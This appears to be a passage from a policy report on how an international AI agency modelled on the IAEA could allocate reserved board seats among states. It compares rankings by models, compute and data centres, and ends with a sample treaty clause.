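Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's raw data, and official Chinese statistics have put AI use in China much higher than Microsoft does. A government can also raise this score quickly by handing out software. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi has given 35,000 government employees access to Microsoft Copilot. The policy may be sensible, but Microsoft both sells Copilot and publishes the ranking.

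The ability to test and secure AI systems would be especially useful to an agency that verifies compliance with rules, but it is the hardest to find figures for. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks countries, comes closest. It includes categories for responsible AI and for policy and governance, with weights set by a panel of experts, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). But its 42 indicators include the number of AI laws passed, which doesn't show whether anyone in a country can test a model.

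An agency could learn more by giving each country's testers the same model with hidden flaws and seeing who found them. The results would be hard to fake, though some governments would refuse to let anyone grade their experts.

### Whose capability is it?

A nuclear reactor usually stays in one country for decades, and people rarely dispute which country that is. The occupied Zaporizhzhia plant is an exception. With AI, the company that develops a model, the owner of the chips, the building that houses them and the people who use them may all be in different countries.

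Private companies hold most of the capability. They produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, and South Korea produced five, four of them from LG. According to the Israeli news site CTech, Israel's place among the seven leading countries depends on one model, Jamba Large 1.7 from AI21 Labs. If a foreign company bought AI21, the agency would have to decide whether Israel still counted as advanced.

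Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading AI developers use chips that belong to someone else, so ownership does not settle who benefits. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus that it will operate with American companies, and OpenAI will use part of it. Both countries could claim the campus's computing capacity, the Emirates because it is on their territory and the United States because American companies will help run it and will use it.

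Chinese companies legally rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that such rentals would provide about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of the rented capacity in South East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. That would put about 18 per cent of China's compute in South East Asia. A ranking by location would credit this share to Malaysia and its neighbours, and might let Malaysia challenge Australia for the SEAP seat. The institute concedes that the amounts are hard to measure, and iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that cloud companies rarely identify their customers.

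The host government may not know either. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A day earlier, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had confirmed that it delivered a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, since found in Shanghai, to a Malaysian customer, as The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported. Customs records also conflict, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

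The United States can also influence other countries' scores by deciding who may buy the chips. After the US government tightened its licensing rules for South East Asia on 19 November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A test based on AI chips would therefore give one candidate for a seat considerable control over its rivals' scores.

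Models are even harder to tie to a country because, unlike reactors, they can be copied. Letting anyone download and modify a model is now the second most common form of release among notable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models this way, has gained many users in Africa, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. A ministry that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers has much of the model's capability without any of the knowledge needed to build it.

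### Leading models and leading countries

The best model may keep its lead for only a few months, but the next leader usually comes from the same American company or another one, so the change need not affect any country's seat. The order of the countries just below the United States is less stable. On Microsoft's list, China, South Korea, France, Britain and Canada were within two and a half months of one another, so a single good release could have moved any of the other four past China into second place.

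The Stanford tool's rankings change more slowly. An earlier edition ranked the United States, China, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates as the top five, according to Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*. In the 2025 edition, the United States and China kept their places and India moved up to third.

That edition used data only up to 2024, according to the release notes in Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024*. A year's delay would hardly matter in a ranking of reactors, but it matters in AI because the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70 per cent of the capacity in use at any time is less than a year old. Large new sites could reorder the countries below the leaders within one or two years. For example, most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic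 countries, but in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, France has 37 per cent of it by 2031 if companies build most of what they have announced.

A fixed standard would go out of date even sooner. Israel was less than a year behind GPT-5, so if all seven countries kept pace, each would have a model as good as GPT-5 within a year. A rule that reserved seats for states with such a model would then admit more states every year, unlike a rule that always chose the top ten.

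### The IAEA formula with AI data

The table shows three measures to which an agency could apply the IAEA's rule of ten states plus area leaders: the best model, computing power including announced projects, and the number of data centres. The figures come from Microsoft's list, TRG's ranking and Stanford HAI. Ranks are in brackets, and a dash means that the state is not on the published list.

| State | Area | Best model, months behind the leader | Compute including plans, million H100-equivalents | Data centres |
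|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | North America | 0 (1) | 39.7 (1) | 5,427 (1) |
| China | Far East | 5.3 (2) | 0.4 (7) | 449 (4) |
| South Korea | Far East | 5.9 (3) | 5.1 (4) | – |
| France | Western Europe | 7.0 (4) | 2.4 (5) | 322 (6) |
| United Kingdom | Western Europe | 7.7 (5) | 0.12 (8) | 523 (3) |
| Canada | North America | 7.8 (6) | – | 337 (5) |
| Israel | none | 11.6 (7) | – | – |
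| United Arab Emirates | MESA | – | 23.1 (2) | – |
| Saudi Arabia | MESA | – | 7.2 (3) | – |
| India | MESA | – | 1.2 (6) | 153 (14) |
| Finland | Western Europe | – | 0.07 (9) | – |
| Germany | Western Europe | – | 0.05 (10) | 529 (2) |
| Australia | SEAP | – | – | 314 (7) |
| Netherlands | Western Europe | – | – | 298 (8) |
| Russia | Eastern Europe | – | – | 251 (9) |
| Japan | Far East | – | – | 222 (10) |
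| Brazil | Latin America | – | – | 197 (11) |

None of these is a good measure alone. The number of data centres ignores their size, as Stanford HAI warns, and the compute figures include facilities that may never be built. But governments could still use these measures to argue over who is most advanced.

The list of models is too short to fill ten places. It also can't be used to find a leader in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa or SEAP, because no state there has a model among the 200 best. This example uses the number of data centres to break ties and to choose the leaders of any areas left over. No African state appears on any of the lists, so South Africa's lead in its area is an assumption.

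The three measures can also be combined. Suppose that on each one the top state gets 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. IAEA members could not agree on weights for their own indicators, so the example tries two sets. One favours states that build models and the other favours states that host computers:

builders' score = 3 × models + 1 × compute + 1 × data centres

hosts' score = 1 × models + 2 × compute + 2 × data centres

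The next table shows which states would get a seat. "Ten" means a state is among the ten most advanced, and "area" means it qualifies only as the most advanced in its area.

| State | Models | Compute including plans | Data centres | Builders' weights | Hosts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ten | ten | ten | ten | ten |
| China | ten | ten | ten | ten | ten |
| France | ten | ten | ten | ten | ten |
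| United Kingdom | ten | ten | ten | ten | ten |
| Germany | ten | ten | ten | ten | ten |
| Australia | ten | area | ten | area | area |
| Russia | area | area | ten | area | area |
| Brazil | area | area | area | area | area |
| South Africa (assumed) | area | area | area | area | area |
| South Korea | ten | ten | – | ten | ten |
| Canada | ten | – | ten | ten | ten |
| India | area | ten | area | – | ten |
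| United Arab Emirates | – | ten | – | ten | ten |
| Saudi Arabia | – | ten | – | ten | ten |
| Israel | ten | – | – | ten | – |
| Netherlands | ten | – | ten | – | – |
| Finland | – | ten | – | – | – |
| Japan | – | – | ten | – | – |
| **Seats** | **14** | **14** | **13** | **14** | **14** |

Nine states get a seat under every test, and whether the other nine get one depends on which test is used. Several of the first nine are safe because of the area they are in. Brazil, for example, always gets a seat even though it has no model among the 200 best. South Korea has the third-best model in the world but can lose its seat because China and Japan are in the same area. Germany's seat is less secure than its row in the table suggests, because under the models test it gets in only on the tie-break.

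Ranking states by number of data centres, perhaps the crudest of the three measures, produces the same 13 states that appear to have held the IAEA's designated seats in 2025–26. The match is a coincidence and depends on the assumption about South Africa, but it would give those governments a reason to recommend this measure.

Both sets of weights put the same nine states in the top ten. The tenth place goes to Israel under the builders' weights and to India under the hosts'. Israel has 4 points for models and India has 5 for compute, so Israel ranks higher only if models count for more than 1.25 times as much as compute. Almost all of India's compute figure comes from one planned site in Gujarat, so a company's building plans could decide which of the two gets a seat.

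India's loss of a seat under the builders' weights also depends on plans. India would normally get a seat as the most advanced state in the Middle East and South Asia, but the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are already among the ten most advanced states overall, so the area gets no extra seat. Without the compute measure, both Gulf states drop out of the ten and India gets its seat back.

Adding up ranks hides how far apart the states are, a weakness that India complained of at the ILO in 1922. Germany gets nine points for its data centres and the United States ten, although the United States has ten times as many. Scoring states in proportion to their figures would preserve that gap, but the American lead is so large that most other states would be bunched near zero on data centres.

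### Are only the lower places in dispute?

The United States would be hard to leave out on any measure of AI development. It scores 78.60 on the Stanford tool, against 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Its lead over China is much larger than China's lead over India.

China is clearly second on existing compute and on the number of notable models, with six times as many as South Korea in 2025. Its lead over South Korea on model quality was much narrower, at about two and a half weeks. China still gets a seat under all five versions of the formula, even though TRG ranks it seventh. The rankings disagree on which country is the most advanced after the United States and China are set aside. It is South Korea on models, India on Stanford's tool, the Emirates on TRG's ranking and Germany on data centres.

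Only a measure of AI use would put seats for the United States and China in doubt. The United States ranks 21st on Microsoft's figures for use, so it would get a seat only as the leader of North America, and only if it ranked above Canada. China would probably get no seat. The Far East may well have no state among the ten, since South Korea ranks 12th, but South Korea and Japan both rank above China and would be ahead of it for the area's seat. Use would be a poor test for an agency that wanted to inspect AI laboratories in the United States and China, because it could leave both countries off the board.

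### What happens to Israel

Israel belongs to no area group, so the choice of measure can decide whether it gets a seat at all. If the agency judges states mainly by their models, Israel is among the ten most advanced and gets a designated seat. If it judges them by compute or data centres, Israel gets no designated seat and, under the IAEA's rules, cannot stand for an elected one either.

Under the models test, putting Israel in MESA, as the IAEA Board's chairman proposed in 1997, would also reduce the number of designated seats from 14 to 13. MESA would then have a state among the ten, so it would lose the separate seat for its leader, which in this example goes to India. India and the Gulf states would therefore have a reason to keep Israel out of MESA that is unrelated to the conflict in the Middle East. Putting Israel in Western Europe, as Slovenia later suggested, would not eliminate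 any seats, because that area already has several states among the ten.

On the measures where Israel ranks outside the top ten, joining MESA would not earn it a designated seat, because India or the Emirates would still rank higher. Israel would gain only the right to stand for election.

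## Writing a reserved-seat clause for an AI agency

Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA mostly describe what its inspectors would do. Few specify who would sit on its board, so a drafter has little to copy apart from the older treaties.

### What the proposals say about the board

OpenAI's leaders helped to popularise the idea of an IAEA for AI in May 2023, when they called for an international authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits. They did not say who would run it. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) discusses how an agency could verify that states comply and why enforcement would be hard, but not which states would vote on a violation. The omission is surprising because *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which Wasil co-wrote, calls the selection of the Board and the Director General the most consequential part of the IAEA's governance structure.

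In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The proposal has five phases, from the first joint tests of leading models to trial inspections of data centres, and none includes setting up a governing body.

Critics have mostly raised other objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, reports three common ones: the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, AI changes faster than institutions do, and governments do not agree on the risks. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, opposes a single agency because UN members are too divided and a few countries and companies hold most of the expertise. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that deciding which functions AI governance needs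 matters more than deciding which institution to copy. Starting with functions is sensible, but they also affect who has to be on the board, since an agency that inspects data centres needs the United States in a way that one publishing research does not.

Two proposals name the states that should come first. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson (2025) wants the United States and China to start negotiating immediately so that the UN can convene a first version of the agency by 2028.

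The other is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give power to an Executive Council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve short-notice inspections. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. Only Council members would fund the regular budget. Other states could attend some debates by invitation, and negotiations would decide whether any joined the Council.

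Scher and colleagues write that this Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board. The IAEA does, but 18 of its 35 members can outvote the United States, while either of the proposed Council's two members could block any decision. A closer precedent is the American attempt in 1954 to settle matters with the Soviet Union alone.

The case for such a small council is that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer states have to approve a change. That matters for technical limits that may need revising within weeks. But because decisions require consensus, either founder could presumably keep out a third member. France or South Korea would have to accept the rules first and hope to get a vote later.

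### What governments have asked for

Developing countries have mainly asked to take part in AI governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that, of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, seven countries took part in all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

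He was speaking a day after 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and will host. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South's call. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes its guiding idea as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that any state may join, and that a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. In August the members were still settling WAICO's leadership and governance.

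Ten African states were among WAICO's first signatories, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. SESEC's later list of 37 members includes 13 African states, or 35 per cent, compared with roughly a quarter of the IAEA's members. Six WAICO founders also belong to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) welcomes a step towards rules that serve more than the "technologically advanced countries".

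These are requests for training, technology and a voice, but none specifies a number of seats. Neither the African Union nor the Group of 77 seems to have published a formula for an AI agency's board. They have good reason to write one before negotiations start, because every elected seat that African states have gained at the IAEA since 1956 has required an amendment.

WAICO is unlikely to become the agency that inspects the leading laboratories, because China is the only one of the seven countries on Microsoft's list of leading model-builders that is also among the 37 members that SESEC lists. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first of what are now 38 founding members to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

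The United States has objected to any global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. It has instead gathered partners in Pax Silica, an initiative on trusted supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. India joined in February 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Each of the two leading states therefore has a group that the other has not joined, and neither seems to have said publicly how it would share a board with the other.

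### An open phrase, indicators or names

Naming the states, as Scher and colleagues do, prevents any dispute over who holds the reserved seats when the agency starts work. The danger, which the IAEA's founders saw in 1955, is that the list goes out of date while the states on it keep the power to reject a new list.

An open phrase such as "most advanced in AI" is easier to agree on and can still apply after the technology changes. Belfield concedes that controls based on computing power would make much less sense if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. A board applying an open phrase could then judge states by something other than computing power. But the members already on the board would decide what the phrase meant, and a challenger in South Korea's position at the IAEA would have no standard to cite.

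A state challenging the allocation of seats can cite published indicators, as India did with the labour organisation's points in 1922. But publishing indicators also tempts governments to raise their scores for their own sake. The published figures on AI are based largely on estimates and announcements.

An agency with inspectors would have better figures. The agency that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so it would know how much large-scale capacity each member had. A ranking based on inspectors' counts would leave out planned data centres. It would also credit Malaysia with chips that Chinese companies rent there, although those chips are a poor guide to Malaysian expertise. Crediting the host country is tolerable for an inspection agency, because the government that controls the territory has to let the inspectors in.

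### Who decides, and who picks the first board

An outgoing board can weigh factors that no formula covers and spare a government a public defeat. But it tends to reappoint its own members, as the IAEA's Preparatory Commission did in 1957.

A vote of the full membership would come closest to what Guterres asked for. But governments can vote on any grounds, as Russia found at the aviation and shipping organisations, and an AI agency has more to lose from such a vote. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and China. If a majority voted either of them off the board, that state might close its data centres to inspectors.

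An independent panel would keep the choice further from politics. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson credit much of the IAEA's success to a secretariat insulated from politics. They cite Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted the American position in 2003 by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq.

Experts can also be too insulated from governments. Bryson served as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 members, and the two describe experts who had little contact with the governments they were supposed to advise. They picked their own topics, and a steering committee then chose among their projects in private. A panel that ranks states needs a much narrower job, such as reporting how much computing capacity inspectors have counted in each country. If it had to decide which states were "most advanced", its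 members would soon face the pressure that governments now put on each other.

None of these methods works for the first board, which has no predecessor and no inspection data. If Robinson's talks between the United States and China produced the agency, the two countries would probably write rules under which they both qualified, as the twelve drafting states did in 1956. WAICO's founders opened the agreement to everyone and left much of the governance for later. That brought in 37 members within weeks, including only one of the two states that matter most.

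Listing the first members in the treaty, with an expiry date, seems the least bad solution. The incumbents would then need an amendment to stay, and treaties are hard to amend. The IAEA's amendment to enlarge its Board has been pending since 1999.

### Terms and removal

The right term length depends on how fast the rankings change. If AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the world capacity counted when a seat is filled will be only 9 per cent of the total two years later, and 3 per cent after three years. One-year terms, as at the IAEA, would keep the board most up to date, but a delayed shipment of chips could then lead to a dispute over a seat. Two-year terms are a reasonable compromise because they would make such disputes less frequent while still keeping the board fairly current.

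Grounds for removal are harder to choose. The IAEA's Board needs no stated reason to drop a member, which allowed it to act against apartheid South Africa in 1977. But if an AI agency had the same rule, a leading state thinking of joining would know that a majority could remove it over a war or a trade dispute.

The alternative is to act only on a proven violation of the agency's own rules. The chemical weapons organisation did this in 2021, when it found Syria in violation and suspended its privileges, as Wasil recounts, although Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Russia lost its own seat on the organisation's Executive Council in a 2023 election, without any finding against it. The United States accused Russia the following year of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil notes that the organisation had opened no official investigation.

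For a leading AI state, losing the vote is probably a better penalty than losing the seat. The state would still hear the evidence and argue its case, and would have less reason to expel the inspectors.

### How many seats, and how to change the number

Treaties normally give each member one vote, as Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, point out. Reserved seats are a way of giving some states more influence without breaking that rule. How much more depends on the share. If a board of *N* members has *R* reserved seats, and important decisions need two-thirds of the votes, the reserved members can block a decision on their own whenever

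*R* > *N*/3.

Leading states would want to be above this line because they would pay most of the costs and open the most buildings to inspection. Belgium gave the same reason in the 1980s when it defended the West's "blocking third". Other states would want them below the line, because a board that can't act against its leading members isn't much use to everyone else.

Schouten and colleagues also mention exceptions to the one-vote rule for regional economic integration organisations, such as the European Union. A drafter should therefore state whether the EU could claim a seat by combining its members' computing capacity.

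Requiring ratification for any change in the number of seats protects states from rules they never accepted, but it can also block changes to the board, as it has at the IAEA. A formula adjusts the number of seats automatically, but it can produce results nobody intended, such as a board that shrinks because one country overtakes another.

Scher and colleagues combine the two methods for technical limits. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Seats do not need emergency changes, but a treaty could still separate the parts that should be hard to change, such as the ratio of reserved to elected seats, from the definition of computing capacity, which will need regular revision.

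### Would reserved seats reward racing?

Reserving a seat for the most advanced states seems to reward faster AI development, which conflicts with the agency's purpose if it exists to slow AI down. The conflict would be worst under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training). A state trying to win a seat with its best new model would have a reason to break that limit. Ranking states by the chips in monitored buildings removes that incentive, but it still rewards buying chips.

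Reserved seats might set off some wasteful chip buying among countries near tenth place, but they would hardly affect the race at the front. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, or roughly $31,000 each. Germany was tenth on TRG's list with about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so a government could match it by spending about $1.6 billion on chips, and several might pay that for a vote. The United States has around 12 million H100-equivalents, which would cost nearly $400 billion at the same price. No government would spend that much to get onto a board, and the United States would qualify whether it sped up or slowed down.

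The leading states are the hardest to attract by means other than a reserved seat. Belfield would let states import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. That is a strong incentive for countries that buy their chips abroad, but a weak one for the United States, whose companies design most of them, and for China, which American export controls already cut off from the best ones. A vote on the rules is one of the few things an agency can offer either country.

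The case for including the leaders therefore seems stronger than the worry about racing, but it mainly supports seats for the United States and China. The argument for reserving more than two seats is that other states may catch up, and that a board on which only two states have secure seats would look to everyone else like the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Should a seat depend on safety or inspections?

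A board that judges inspectors' reports would have more authority if its own members admitted inspectors. An AI agency that did not require this could repeat the division in the nuclear system, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states judge others on obligations they do not have themselves.

Making a reserved seat conditional on safety in general would be a mistake, because governments do not agree on what safe AI development is, and a majority could choose a definition that shuts out a rival. It is much easier to establish whether a country lets inspectors in.

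Even an inspection condition could keep out the states that the agency most needs. The United States and China would both worry about spies among the inspectors, and each might wait for the other to accept inspections first. If the agency covered only non-military uses of AI, a government could also keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 has this limit, according to draft terms that the UN (2025) circulated that July.

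The clause could avoid this problem by building the condition into the measurement and counting only the capacity that inspectors can visit. A government could then keep some sites closed without forfeiting its seat. The United States could close half of its capacity to inspectors and still rank first. This is a weakness if the aim is full inspection, but it would at least let the agency start with both leading states on its board.

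### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration of how these choices fit together.

> **Illustration: composition of the Board**
>
> 1. The Board has ten reserved seats. It also has one elected seat for every six member states, rounded up, with a minimum of 24 elected seats.
> 2. The reserved seats go to the ten members with the most civilian AI computing capacity in operation on their territory. An independent panel publishes the ranking every year. Only capacity that the agency's inspectors can visit counts, but in a member's first two years the panel accepts that member's declaration.
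> 3. Reserved terms last two years. A member that enters the top ten during a term takes an extra seat at once, and no member loses its seat before the term ends. The Board may have at most two extra seats at a time.
> 4. If two-thirds of the other Board members find that a member has broken the agency's rules, it keeps its seat but loses its vote until they find that it has complied.
> 5. Annex A places every state in a region, whether or not it has joined the agency. The regions share the elected seats in proportion to the number of member states in each. All member states vote to fill these seats for two-year terms.
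> 6. The states named in Annex B hold the reserved seats for the first two years only. Annex C defines computing capacity, and the General Conference may change that definition by a two-thirds vote.

The table compares the result with the IAEA's Board.

| Board | Seats | Reserved | Reserved share | Votes that block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA now | 35 | 13 | 37% | 12 |
| IAEA under the 1999 amendment | 43 | 18 | 42% | 15 |
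| Illustration, agency with 60 members | 34 | 10 | 29% | 12 |
| The same, with two extra seats | 36 | 12 | 33% | 13 |
| Illustration, agency with 182 members | 41 | 10 | 24% | 14 |

The reserved members could never block a two-thirds decision by themselves, but with two extra seats in a small agency they would be only one vote short, so the clause allows no more than two extra seats. If every state in the world joined, the Board would have 43 members, the size IAEA members approved in 1999.

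### Testing the clause

**A new leading state joins.** Suppose the agency starts with China but without the United States, which joins a year later. The United States declares its capacity, enters the top ten and takes an extra seat without waiting for a vacancy or an amendment. The state that drops to eleventh keeps its seat until the end of the term. The clause provides a seat for a new leading state by design, whereas China could take its IAEA seat in 1984 only because the old formula happened to leave room for it.

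A new member could exaggerate its declaration, since nobody checks it for up to two years. Inspectors would eventually find out, and the Board could then suspend the member's vote. If three leading states joined in the same term, the third would have to wait.

**If a leading state is accused of breaking the rules**, the other 33 members of the 34-member board decide, and 22 of them must agree to find a violation. The accused state needs 12 supporters to block the finding, so the other nine reserved members could not protect it without help from elected members. The IAEA's Board finds violations by simple majority. This clause requires more votes because its finding triggers an automatic penalty.

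The clause can't make a powerful state comply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that violators could lose access to computing capacity under international control, but that penalty would hurt Togo far more than the United States. A state that objects strongly enough can also leave, as the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. If it stays but shuts inspectors out of all its data centres, its capacity counts as zero and it loses its seat when the term ends, which could be two years later.

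**A state belongs to no region.** Annex A prevents this by assigning every state to a region in advance, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does. Governments would then have to settle where Israel belongs during the negotiations, and Arab governments could refuse to sign. That might delay the agency, but no government could reopen the question later by rejecting an application. Backovsky and Bryson describe such a dispute at the Global Partnership's 2022 meeting in Tokyo, where members spent much of their time trying and failing to persuade one member to accept another country's application.

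The clause also removes the reason for keeping neighbours out. At the IAEA, admitting six Pacific island states to the South East Asia and the Pacific group would nearly double the wait for a seat. Under the clause, six new members would add one elected seat. If Australia held a reserved seat and the rest took equal turns, the average wait would rise only from about 8.7 years to 9.2. These waits are still long, about as long as those African states complained of in 1977, but they would not keep growing with the membership.

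Taiwan would remain outside the agency, but Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, by agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Inspectors would then have access to Taiwan's computing capacity, but it would not count towards any member's rank.

**A state's rank jumps within a year.** If the first large part of the Abu Dhabi campus opened and lifted the United Arab Emirates into the top ten, the country would take an extra seat as soon as the panel published its next ranking. The state in eleventh place would have until the end of the term to catch up. That state could have fallen behind even while building quickly, because a country that doubles its capacity in a year when world capacity grows 3.3-fold loses about two-fifths of its share.

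The clause works less well when a state advances through better ideas instead of more chips. If researchers in Israel found a way to train a leading model on a few thousand chips, Israel's rank would not change, although the agency would urgently need its cooperation. The only remedy is to change the definition in Annex C, which would require two-thirds of the states voting in the General Conference to agree that computing capacity no longer showed which states were most advanced. The ten reserved members could not block the change alone, since they would have only ten votes.
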